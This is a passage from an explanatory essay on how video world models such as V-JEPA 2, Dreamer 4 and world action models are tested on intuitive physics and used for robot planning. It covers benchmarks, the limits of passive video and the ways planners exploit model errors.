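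*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) studied video generators that make clips by removing random noise step by step. It ran this process backwards on existing clips and trained a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible events using the generator's internal activity. On new clips, the classifier was right 81.3 per cent of the time for the generator WAN and 71.4 per cent for V-JEPA 2. Yet generators often produce videos that break the same physical laws. A network can evidently contain information about what is possible without that information controlling its output, which is what a planner depends on.

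V-JEPA's performance on IntPhys also depended on its training footage. Garrido and colleagues found that it did best after training on tutorials, such as cooking videos, and was close to chance after training on Something-Something, a collection of about 200,000 short clips of people throwing, uncovering and otherwise handling things. The amount of video probably doesn't explain the difference, because 128 hours of tutorials were enough to beat chance and the short clips add up to more than that. These IntPhys results don't support my earlier suggestion that video of people handling objects might teach a model more about causes. But IntPhys mostly tests whether objects persist and keep their shape, so a test of pushes might come out differently.

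V-JEPA was weakest on solidity and collisions, which a robot would most need to understand. On the GRASP tests of both, it did no better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suspect that its frame rate is too low and that collisions are rare in its training videos. They also suggest that a learner may have to act on objects to understand how they interact, and note that V-JEPA predicts "only as an observer".

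### Harder tests

IntPhys 2 uses photorealistic scenes in which the object is always out of view for a while, either because something hides it or because the camera turns away. As with PLATO's pillars, the clips come in sets of four. For example, a ball can roll straight on if the path is clear, but not if there is a brick in the way. People judged 96.4 per cent of the clips correctly. In 2025, V-JEPA 2 got 57.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55.6 per cent. These scores are inflated, because Bordes and colleagues tried most models with about a dozen settings and reported the best result.

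Such choices can change scores a lot. V-JEPA's 66 per cent on GRASP came from using whichever number of past frames worked best for each physical principle. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for every clip and got 50.7 per cent, which is close to chance. Further training on video raised this to 55.6 per cent, and a version that also learned from physical measurements over time reached 57.8. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the fixed setting is more relevant to robots, which can't choose their settings after seeing the answers.

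Higher scores on IntPhys 2 have come from training a classifier on the model's features, as Esmati and colleagues did. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026) reported 78.4 per cent for V-JEPA 2 and 76.5 per cent for VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. All its percentages are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test set was small and that the two models differed by a single item. V-JEPA 2 scored 41 per cent with a simpler classifier, so the result depends heavily on the classifier used.

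CausalVQA, which Meta released alongside IntPhys 2, consists of text questions about real videos. Some ask what happened, and others ask what might happen next, what somebody should do to reach a goal, or what would have happened if something had been different. Together they cover all three of Pearl's levels. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reported that large models were getting better at questions about what happened but still struggled with what might or could have happened. People scored between 85 and 95 per cent across CausalVQA and two other benchmarks. A high model score on CausalVQA would be hard to interpret, because the model may have learned from text that a dropped glass breaks.

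### Generating what comes next

Other tests have the model generate the continuation itself. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 small experiments filmed from three angles. One experiment uses a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The model receives a still picture or the first three seconds of video, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends mainly on whether things move where and when they do in the real video.

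The researchers performed each experiment twice, and a score of 100 means matching the first take as well as the second take does. The maximum is therefore set by physical variation between takes, not by human performance. The areas of movement in the two real takes overlapped by 0.68, where 1 is perfect overlap. For the best generator, VideoPoet, the overlap between generated and real movement was 0.20. VideoPoet's total score in January 2025 was 29.5.

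Visual realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy. An AI judge found OpenAI's Sora the hardest to tell from real footage, but Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because its videos kept cutting to new camera angles. In a video from another generator, Runway Gen 3, a burning match went into a glass of water, where a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire, even though every frame looked fine. In their survey, Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish between frames that follow smoothly from one another and a world that stays consistent.

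Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear descriptions. In one case, a ball rolls out of a pipe towards a duck, but neither the picture nor the description indicated its speed. They corrected the descriptions, removed irrelevant movements from the reference videos and changed the scoring, which also changed the models' ranking. The newest scores on this version come from *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that generates three clips and keeps the one it rates most plausible.

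| Model | Date | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, original descriptions, one run | October 2025 | 40.6 |
| Sora 2, original descriptions | April 2026 | 15.7 |
| Sora 2, improved descriptions | April 2026 | 26.5 |
| Grok Imagine Video, improved descriptions | June 2026 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | November 2026 | 34.8 |
| MiniMax-H3 | November 2026 | 40.6 |
| MiniMax-H3, best of three chosen by SPAR | November 2026 | 44.5 |

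Sora 2's score fell by more than half in six months while its name stayed the same, so an old score may be a poor guide to the version people use now. The best score for a single clip was the same in November 2026 as in October 2025, at least among the models in these two studies. The measure is also strict, since a generated duck that plausibly falls to the left loses points if the real one fell to the right.

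Other benchmarks rank the models differently. VideoPhy-2 Hard uses an AI judge to decide whether a clip follows its written prompt and looks physically plausible. In November 2026, MiniMax-H3 passed 59.8 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano only 16.1 per cent, although Cosmos3-Nano scored a respectable 33.1 on Physics-IQ Verified.

### A ball above a hole

Even with matched clips, prediction error can follow something other than physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopping or falling further. V-JEPA 2's average error came out like this:

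| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Hole | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. V-JEPA 2 would therefore appear to understand support if tested only with the hole, but not if tested only with the platform. The drawbridge experiments with infants had a similar problem, because some infants looked longer at any large swing.

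Hristov and colleagues also tried using the error as an alarm. They set a cut-off using separate clips and classed any clip with a higher error as impossible. This wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips, including every one in which a ball came to rest on the platform. A robot with this alarm might stop during ordinary events, such as someone putting a cup on a table.

This result comes from one type of event in one simulator, so it doesn't invalidate V-JEPA's results on IntPhys. But V-JEPA 2 gave other odd results. On videos of objects interacting, its error was usually higher for a frozen frame than for the original clip, and changing the colours throughout a clip could lower the error.

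*PhysForce* (2026) defends the error as a physics signal because rewarding generators for a low V-JEPA error has repeatedly improved their Physics-IQ scores, and by more than rewards based on pixels or on a language model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. Choosing whichever of three MiniMax-H3 clips had the lowest V-JEPA 2 error raised the score from 40.6 to 42.9. But this method could prefer a clip in which a cup fails to crumple under a heavy load, because such a clip is easier to predict. SPAR, which subtracts the error on frozen frames from the same clip, raised the score to 44.5. So the error contains some information about physics, enough to choose slightly better clips but not enough to flag physics violations reliably.

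### Good predictions from the wrong law

A model could also predict well without learning the law that governs the scene. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on clips from a simple two-dimensional simulator of balls rolling, colliding and flying through the air, so the correct outcome of every clip was known. They then tested the generators in three ways.

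1. **Inside the training range.** The speeds and sizes were new but within the range of the training clips. The generators were very accurate, and bigger models with more data did better.
2. **New combinations.** Familiar objects appeared together in ways the generators had not seen. With more varied combinations in training, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67 to 10 per cent.
3. **Outside the range.** The balls were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training. Errors were about ten times as large, and bigger models and more data didn't fix them.

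The generators seemed to imitate the most similar training clip. Suppose the fastest ball in training moves at 4 metres per second, and a ball at 6 metres per second hits an identical one at rest. If the collision loses no energy, the second ball always leaves at the first ball's speed, here 6 metres per second. A generator that copies its nearest example would make it leave at about 4. Colour often had more influence than shape, so a generator that had seen only red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square. Motamed and colleagues saw something similar in a commercial-scale model, Google's Lumiere, which turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating.

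The second result is encouraging because internet video contains a huge variety of combinations. The third is a problem for a planner, which may well consider a harder push than any on film. Esmati and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation that again found that larger generators fail to extrapolate. Their own study is more hopeful. They could read physical quantities for Kang's simulated objects from inside the generators, so the failure may lie partly in how generators use what they have learned.

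Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits, given as coordinates rather than video, until it predicted future positions almost perfectly. Newton's law explains these orbits by a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula was not Newton's. It made no physical sense, and it changed with the set of solar systems they used.

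A network can predict a planet's path without learning the force of gravity, because planets move in ellipses and the network can continue an ellipse after seeing part of it. Knowing the force matters when something intervenes. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second, and if something suddenly sped it up to more than 42, it would leave the Sun for good. Newton's law gives this answer from the Earth's position and new speed. A network that has only learned to continue ellipses has no basis for predicting it, since nothing ever pushed the planets in its data.

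This failure isn't inevitable. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network but had it predict positions as continuous numbers, added noise to its inputs during training, and limited how far back it could look. The network learned to fit ellipses when it had a long history, but developed an internal representation of Newton's force when it had only the most recent positions. The researchers didn't give it the law, although the short history builds in one of Newton's assumptions, that what happens next depends only on the present state. So a network can learn a law of motion from observation alone when everything relevant is visible and it has the right restrictions. These researchers, however, had the advantage of knowing which law to look for.

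### What does a passed test show?

Like an infant's long look, a passed test shows at most that a model can predict how things usually move, not what would happen if it pushed them. A perfect model of the year-long lobby film would pass, because its prediction error would jump at a clip with the lamp on and the door shut. It would pass however the building was wired, so no test of this kind can show whether a model correctly predicts what flipping the switch would do.

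Many researchers expect training on broad enough video to work better than this example suggests. They argue that predicting the next frame forces a model to learn how things move, much as predicting the next word led language models to learn grammar. Motamed and colleagues are also optimistic that prediction alone could produce a much better understanding, but they leave open whether interaction will be necessary.

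Physics-IQ provides one of the better arguments for optimism about passive video. The experimenters put the duck among the dominoes to see what would happen, and no hidden cause influenced both their choice and how the dominoes fell. A model that correctly continues the row with and without the duck has therefore predicted the effect of an intervention. Internet video also shows many people dropping, stacking and knocking over things in unusual combinations, often without knowing what will happen. If the objects are in full view, the usual result of a knock in these videos is also what would happen if a robot caused the same knock.

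I think this argument is right for visible mechanics, and the lamp and door are a poor analogy for a ball hitting a domino. But it doesn't extend to the merging driver's glance or the wet table, where people chose their actions for reasons the camera didn't record. Current generators also score around 40 out of 100, which suggests they have learned only part of what they could from such footage. And the duck is already in the picture when the generator starts, so the generator never has to work out which motor command would put the duck there.

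Models that accept actions can be tested more directly. Hristov and colleagues kept the real outcome of a movement fixed and gave three action-conditioned models the correct action, no movement or the reverse movement. The wrong actions increased the prediction error in all three models, so their predictions depend on the action. This test can't be used on purely passive models such as V-JEPA, because they have no input for an action.

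## How much action data do today's planners add to video?

A planner needs a model that takes actions as input, so engineers usually train a model on video first and then on recordings with action labels. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) describes models from 2022 and 2023 that first learned to predict video without action labels, then learned the effects of their actions by trial and error. V-JEPA 2 is the best-known recent example of this approach.

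### V-JEPA 2 in three stages

In the first stage, Assran and colleagues trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Like V-JEPA, it learned to predict the features of hidden parts of each clip. Its encoder turns frames into features, and its predictor uses those to predict the missing ones.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings from DROID, a public dataset in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. After discarding clips shorter than four seconds, they had just under 62 hours of footage, including failed attempts. That is about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video.

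They call this footage "unlabeled" because they used no rewards, task names or success labels. But each frame comes with the arm's position, orientation and gripper opening, and the change from one frame to the next serves as an action label.

The new predictor takes in the frames, arm states and actions so far and predicts the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. Training reduces

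loss = average of |P(frames, arm states and actions so far) − E(next frame)|

where E is the frozen encoder and P is the new predictor. A second term does the same for a prediction two steps ahead, which keeps errors from building up as quickly.

The part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts what a movement will do therefore learned this from the 62 hours of robot data. The million hours of video supplied the features it predicts, and good features can make that learning far easier.

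The third stage is planning. Somebody gives the robot a photograph of the goal, and the planner scores each candidate movement a by

cost(a) = |P(current frame, arm state, a) − E(goal photograph)|

The planner tries 800 random movements, keeps the best 10, and draws the next 800 from around those, for ten rounds in total. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

In these experiments the planner looked only one movement ahead. To help it move an object across the table, the researchers gave it three photographs to work towards, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner spent 4 movements on the first, 10 on the second and 4 on the third. The researchers had therefore already done much of what we would normally call planning.

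### Cups and boxes

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, running 10 trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded movements instead of planning. Octo was trained on more than a million robot recordings and then further trained on DROID. In the second laboratory, they also ran a planner on an early version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which was trained on 20 million hours of video and then on DROID's video and actions.

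| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | 70% | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
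| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room with one cheap camera, but the samples are small. The best result with an object, 16 successes in 20 trials, is compatible with a true success rate from 56 to 94 per cent, and even 94 per cent would be too low for a robot carrying boiling water.

Cosmos had seen about 20 times as much passive video as V-JEPA 2 and did worse, so performance depends on more than the amount of video. But the comparison is a little unfair to Cosmos, which tried only 80 candidates per round, a tenth as many as V-JEPA 2, and still took four minutes to plan a movement. Neither comparison shows how much the internet video contributed to V-JEPA 2's success, because the models differ in too many other ways.

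The researchers also compared the model's predictions for the same arm movement with the gripper open and closed. The model predicted that the cup would move with a closed gripper and stay in place with an open one.

The most instructive failures involved the camera's position. Commands to the arm use directions relative to its base, which is often out of view, so the model has to infer which way is left. When the researchers moved the camera around the table through about 50 degrees, the error in that inference changed almost in proportion to the camera's angle. They had tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked. In one test, the movement the model rated best pointed the right way but went only about half as far as it should have. Replanning corrects such mistakes when the task is to reach a point in space, but it's less useful once the arm has knocked something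 over.

Assran and colleagues also report that predictions get worse over several steps, and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Without the intermediate photographs, picking up and placing an object would require longer plans.

### A hundred hours of Minecraft

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested how little action data is enough for Dreamer 4, a world model for the video game Minecraft. They had 2,541 hours of play with every keystroke and mouse movement recorded. They trained the model several times on all of the video but withheld most of the actions, replacing them with a learned code for "action unknown". They then compared its predictions for the next 16 frames, less than a second of play, with what happened in the game.

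| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Similarity of structure (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is the model's gain as a share of the gain from having all the action labels. With 4 per cent of the labels, the model achieved nearly all of that gain.

In a second, even more encouraging test, the researchers gave the model action labels only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. They tested it in the game's two other dimensions, which look very different and which it had seen only in unlabelled video. It still achieved 76 per cent of the gain in pixel accuracy and 80 per cent of the gain in structure. A model that had seen no video of the Nether, one of those two dimensions, did badly there. The model learned what these places are like from video and used labels from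 elsewhere to learn what the keys do.

This is about the best evidence available for LeCun's view that a little interaction teaches a model a lot. But Minecraft is a favourable case, because the player causes much of what changes on the screen and the keys do much the same thing everywhere. The test also measures predictions only for keys that players actually pressed, while a planner will consider other keys too.

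Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training, but it used all 2,541 labelled hours to do so. It succeeded in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 attempts, each an hour long. The separate experiment with 100 labelled hours shows that few labels are enough for good short predictions, but it doesn't show that they're enough for a long plan.

The diamond experiment also provides some evidence about inferred labels. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay, with actions inferred by a model trained on labelled recordings, and rarely got beyond making sticks. An agent that simply imitated the 2,541 hours with real labels did better, although newer training methods probably account for some of the difference.

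Hafner and colleagues guarded against the bias towards success that affects robot and driving models. They trained the agent's behaviour on stretches of play in which the player accomplished something. At this stage they trained the world model only on an unfiltered sample of all play, because training it on successes would have made its predictions too optimistic.

People also tried 16 tasks, such as building a small wall, inside the game each model generated. They completed 14 with Dreamer 4 and 5 with Oasis, the best rival. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that nobody had built, perhaps because it had learned what players usually do next.

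### Adding a steering wheel to a video generator

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Vid2World*, start with a finished video generator, DynamiCrafter. Such generators usually produce all frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. The researchers change the network so that each frame depends only on the past, then feed in the action that precedes each frame. During training they leave out some actions at random, so the model learns to predict both with and without them. When generating a video, they exaggerate the difference:

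guided prediction = (1 + λ) × prediction with the action − λ × prediction without it

A larger λ makes the video follow commands more closely, up to a point. After training on 95 hours of a shooting game, the model scored 71 per cent better than the best earlier model on a standard measure of video quality. It also correctly ranked three versions of a robot program by how well they closed drawers, but the researchers did not use it to plan.

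Exaggerating the difference could be risky in a planner. Huang and colleagues prove that the method draws futures in proportion to

P(future) × P(action | future)^(1 + λ)

Both factors are observational. On the slip road, 95 per cent of cars yielded in the filmed merges, but only 50 per cent would yield to a planner that always merges. With λ = 1, the generated videos would show 99.7 per cent yielding. A method that makes the model follow its action input more closely can therefore also strengthen the influence of a hidden cause.

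### Predicting the video and the commands together

Many of the strongest robot models of 2026 don't compare candidate movements at all. These "world action models" generate a short video of what should happen next along with the commands to bring it about. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write this as

P(video, commands | past) = P(video | past) × P(commands | video, past)

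The first factor draws on a generator trained on web video. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the commands from the generated frames. DreamZero handles both in one network, after training on about 500 hours of robot recordings. On new tasks and in new places, it made more than twice as much progress as the best models built on image-and-text networks.

DreamZero also needed little data for some kinds of transfer. Adding video without action labels, either 12 minutes of people or 20 minutes of another robot, improved its progress on unseen tasks by more than 42 per cent in relative terms. Thirty minutes of play data with action labels were enough to adapt the model to a different robot.

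However, a system that generates only one future never evaluates the risky alternatives it might have rejected. Yu proved that, in the ideal case, such a model acts just as an imitator would, so its success isn't evidence that it could predict what happens after an unusual action.

Nvidia's Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, is a base for building such systems. According to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*, the model's training data included 348 million real-world videos and 8 million action samples. In Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), Ming-Yu Liu, head of Nvidia's Cosmos Lab, says the action data set the model apart from an ordinary video generator.

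| System | Video without actions | Recordings with actions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 planner | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours | Compares candidate movements |
| Dreamer 4, label test | About 2,440 hours | 100 hours | Predicts the next 16 frames |
| Dreamer 4, diamond agent | None | 2,541 hours | Trains an agent inside the model |
| Vid2World, shooting game | A pretrained web-video generator | 95 hours | Predicts game video |
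| DreamZero | A pretrained web-video generator | About 500 hours | Issues commands directly |

*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) goes furthest in avoiding action labels. It uses video without them to pretrain even the part of the network that will later issue commands. The model still needs labelled demonstrations before it can control a robot.

### What does the video contribute?

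The cleanest test is to keep the action data fixed and train with and without the video. The results vary enormously.

*Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (2026) reports the largest gain. With the same 50 demonstrations per task, pretraining on DROID video without its action data raised a real robot's average success rate from 10 to 57.5 per cent. This video showed robot arms at work, so it was quite different from typical YouTube footage. Inserting a peg remained difficult, perhaps because it needs precise geometry or a sense of touch.

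In *Surgical WAM* (2026), a model for surgical robots, video pretraining raised the best success rate from 79 to 86 per cent and halved the training steps needed to reach it. Further training on the demonstrations made the pretrained model worse, apparently because it overfitted the few examples and lost some of what it had learned from video.

*LAWM-3D* (2026) found that video of people can be more useful than video of robots for pretraining a world model that is later adapted to robots. Using both kinds of video worked best, improving the average score by about 9 per cent.

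*DreamDojo* (2026) is much less favourable to plain passive prediction, reporting that pretraining on human video in this way brought only "marginal benefits". Adding latent actions brought performance much closer to that of a model pretrained with measured hand movements. It seems to help if the model learns early that something is driving the changes in the video, even before it is trained on the actual actions.

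*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) separates the effects of video and action data most directly, by pretraining on video alone, actions alone, both or neither. Actions alone beat video alone on a benchmark where the robot had to learn a task from examples in its input, but video alone did better on another benchmark without such examples. So hours of video can't be converted into hours of action data at one general rate.

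*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots use the video they predict. It compared models that differed only in whether the part that produces commands could read the predicted frames. Access to those frames raised success by 15 to 16 percentage points when the test changed the lighting, camera angle or layout, but lowered it by 2 to 4 points on familiar tasks.

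They then tampered with the predicted frames while the robot was acting. Mixing noise into the frames made almost no difference, but swapping their order cut success by 24 to 32 points in the altered scenes. The models evidently used the rough course of events and relied little on detail. That may be enough for moving a can across a table, but a planner needs the detail to tell whether a cup will stop at the edge or go over it.

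In all of these comparisons, the final system learned from some action data. The comparisons mostly measure success at tasks people had demonstrated, so even the best of them is little evidence of whether the model can predict the results of actions people wouldn't normally take.

### Two runs from the same moment

A robot recording can't show what would have followed a different movement at the same moment. The paired simulator runs that Resani and Shi use in Do-JEPA can. Besides using them to find which object an action affects, the researchers train the model to predict the difference between a run with the action and one with a reference action, such as doing nothing:

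Δz = z(action) − z(reference)

Here z is the model's summary of the scene. The two runs share everything else, including chance events, so the difference is the effect of the action in that exact situation.

To check whether extra data alone could explain any benefit, the researchers trained a control model on the same runs as separate examples. Comparing the runs might still help. Suppose a model puts a block 1 cm too far to the right in both runs. It still gets the effect of the action right, because the two errors cancel. If it puts the block 1 cm too far right in one run and 1 cm too far left in the other, its error on each run is the same size as before, but it gets the effect wrong by 2 cm. Ordinary training penalises both cases equally, whereas training on the difference between the runs penalises only the second.

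In a simulated block-pushing task with 10,000 pairs of runs, training on the difference cut the error in predicted effects by 28.4 per cent compared with the control. That error was measured in each model's own summary of the scene, which isn't quite what matters for planning. When the researchers trained and tested on an expert's natural sequences of actions, the error measured against the block's actual movement was 13.5 per cent lower than the control's. The benefit depended on which actions the training included. When tested on independently drawn actions, the model trained on the original pairs was 3 per cent worse than the control at predicting how far the block moved, counting only cases where it did move.

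The model needed both training on the difference and the labels marking what changed first to reach 99.95 per cent success at finding the object an action directly affects. Without the labels, it still chose an irrelevant variable every time.

In a second simulator, where a robot finger pushes a block, training on differences from the start cut errors in predicted effects by about 20 per cent when the researchers changed the block's mass and friction, but it made ordinary predictions about 50 per cent worse. Adding the differences at the end, to a model that had already learned to predict, kept part of the benefit without making ordinary predictions worse.

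Better predictions of effects haven't yet produced better plans. When Resani and Shi added the method to an existing planner, the planner's success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original over 600 attempts. In a real kitchen, nobody can restore the exact state, so repeated trials can't show both outcomes for a single moment. They can estimate an action's average effect if researchers assign the actions at random.

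In *CAER*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's own predictions with and without the action, so they don't need paired runs. In training, they give more weight to the parts of the picture where the two predictions differ, such as the hand and the cup, than to the static background. They report that the resulting videos follow commands better and look more physically consistent.

They also acknowledge that this comparison isn't an intervention in Pearl's sense. Suppose a model learns from a log of the office lobby, where the lamp and door always switch together, and treats switching the lamp as the action. It will predict that the door opens only when the lamp comes on. The method will therefore give the door extra weight, and every frame of the log will be consistent with this mistake.

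### Learning how to experiment

A robot may not need to know in advance how the lobby works if it knows how to find out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate records of an expert that first experiments on a system to see what affects what, then uses the results to reach a goal. The agents never experimented during training, but when they could act in the test, they discovered and used causal links that had not appeared in the records.

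This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records contain a procedure for finding the answer rather than the answer itself. A robot trained on records of technicians testing switches in other buildings could learn to flip the lamp on a few times and watch the door. That test would soon show whether the lamp affects the door, which a year of film couldn't establish.

Lampinen and colleagues' records include the expert's actions, so they aren't strictly passive video. A robot that had only watched the technicians would still have to learn which of its own commands flips a switch. The expert also experiments because it doesn't know how the system works, unlike the drivers on the slip road, who act on what they know. The approach also depends on failed experiments doing little harm, as is the case with a lamp but not with merging into traffic.

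### What a few hours of robot data can settle

A modest amount of action data seems to be enough to learn what a command does to a particular body. A command moves a robot arm in much the same way in every kitchen, so examples from a few places carry over to others. This would explain why action labels from Minecraft's forests work in the Nether and why 30 minutes of play data can adapt DreamZero to a new robot. Mistakes are also easy to notice, because the next frame shows the arm in the wrong place.

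Action data doesn't remove the problem of hidden causes, because the people steering the robot also act for reasons the video may not show. Suppose the operators can see which cups are full, but the camera records only the outside of each cup. They move full cups slowly and empty ones fast. Fast movements never cause spills in the recordings, so a planner trained on them to save time would treat speed as safe, even for full cups. Increasing such recordings from 62 hours to 6,200 would not correct the mistake.

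The remedy is to choose the actions differently. If a random number generator set the speed, or a rule that used only what the camera records, the recordings would show how often fast movements spill. A few hours of this might be more useful than hundreds of hours of skilled demonstrations, so hours alone are a poor measure of action data. Free play probably falls between the two, since a person playing with a robot has fewer reasons for each movement but still chooses partly by looking at the cup.

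The effects of actions that nobody tried remain unknown, however people chose the actions they did try. Assran and colleagues therefore limited each planned movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones are rare in the robot recordings. This was sensible, but it relied on the researchers' knowledge of their data, and it restricts only the size of a movement. The limit allows a 5 cm nudge whether it moves an empty cup towards the middle of the table or a full one over the edge.

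## When can a plan made with such a model be trusted to be safe?

The 13 cm limit on V-JEPA 2's movements kept its planner away from actions that its robot data hardly covered. Planners need such limits because they choose the action with the best predicted outcome, which can favor actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the action with the highest estimate, which is too high by about 2.5 on average. This average overestimate would be about 1.5 with 10 actions and 3.2 with the 800 that V-JEPA 2's planner tries in each round.

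Overrating one of several equally good actions does harm only when a better alternative exists. If leaving the cup alone is worth 2 points more than any of the 100 actions, the planner will move the cup 90 per cent of the time, even if the model estimates the value of leaving it alone exactly.

Models also tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar actions, which makes the planner more likely to choose them. If 100 actions are equally good, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 90 familiar ones and 3 for the ten unfamiliar ones, the planner will pick an unfamiliar one about 98 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that better average accuracy therefore doesn't prevent catastrophic failures. They want researchers to measure how far a planner can exploit a model's errors, which papers on video world models rarely do.

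*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example of a controller exploiting a flaw in its world model. In the video game it uses, monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player tries to survive for up to 2,100 time steps. The researchers trained a world model on recordings of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that, in the model but not in the real game, kept the monsters from shooting at all or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

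The researchers could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which survives for 210 steps. Randomness helped because a trick that relies on one exact prediction stops working when the predictions vary. But the middle column doesn't show that 1.15 is the best setting. The researchers learned that by playing the real game, where dying does no harm.

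The planner's search is enough to cause this failure. The recorded player acted at random, so hidden reasons for its actions can't explain the failure.

### Data from where the planner goes

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a fixed set of recordings leaves a planner exposed to this. They compare the planner's policy with any rival policy and prove that

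extra cost of the plan ≤ planning error + ½ × (c_plan + c_rival) × H × model error

The planning error is how much worse the plan does than the rival when both are evaluated in the model. The model error is an average over the training data. Each c is the largest ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a given situation to how often that combination appears in the data. If the plan spends a tenth of its time nudging full cups near an edge, and only one recorded moment in 1,000 shows this, c_plan is at least 100. H grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the plan looks. It is about 90 times the range of possible costs for a horizon of around 10 steps, and 9,900 times that range for around 100 steps.

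No method can remove c_rival, because no planner can compete with a policy that spends its time where there are no data. But c_plan is avoidable. It gets large because the planner chooses actions that lead to states where the model has little data and underestimates the cost. Ross and Bagnell remove c_plan from the bound by carrying out the plan, recording what happens, retraining the model and repeating. Half of each new batch of data comes from the current plan and half from another source, such as an expert.

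In each of two hovering tests on a simulated helicopter, training once on fixed recordings led to good control with only one of the three kinds of recording, whereas the repeated method worked with all three.

Passive video can't supply this sort of data because it is filmed before the planner exists, so it doesn't record the situations that the planner's mistakes lead to. The remedy also requires a real machine to carry out plans from a model that is still poor. Ross and Bagnell stopped a training flight whenever the helicopter strayed too far from hovering, which is easy in a simulator.

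### What the regret bound says about rare actions

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, restate a bound for planners that choose one action and see it through:

regret ≤ ε × ‖α* − α‖ + average of [û(best action) − û(planner's choice)]

- ε is the model's typical error (root mean square) in predicting how well actions turn out, measured over the training data. It leaves out any error that is the same for every action, because that doesn't change which one looks best.
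- α is a weight: how often the planner takes an action in a situation, divided by how often the people or robots in the recordings took it there. α* is the same weight for a perfect planner.
- û is the value the model predicts. The last term is zero or negative for a planner that always takes the action with the best prediction. It can be positive for a cautious planner that stays close to recorded behaviour.

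The proof splits regret, the difference in true value between the best action and the planner's choice, into two parts. The first is the difference in their predicted values, which is the last term. The second is the difference in the model's errors on the two actions. The weights turn this second part into an average over the training data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to the product of ε and the distance between the weights.

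The double bars mean: square the weights, average over the training data and take the square root. For a planner that always takes an action with share p of the data, the weight is 1/p on that share and zero elsewhere, so

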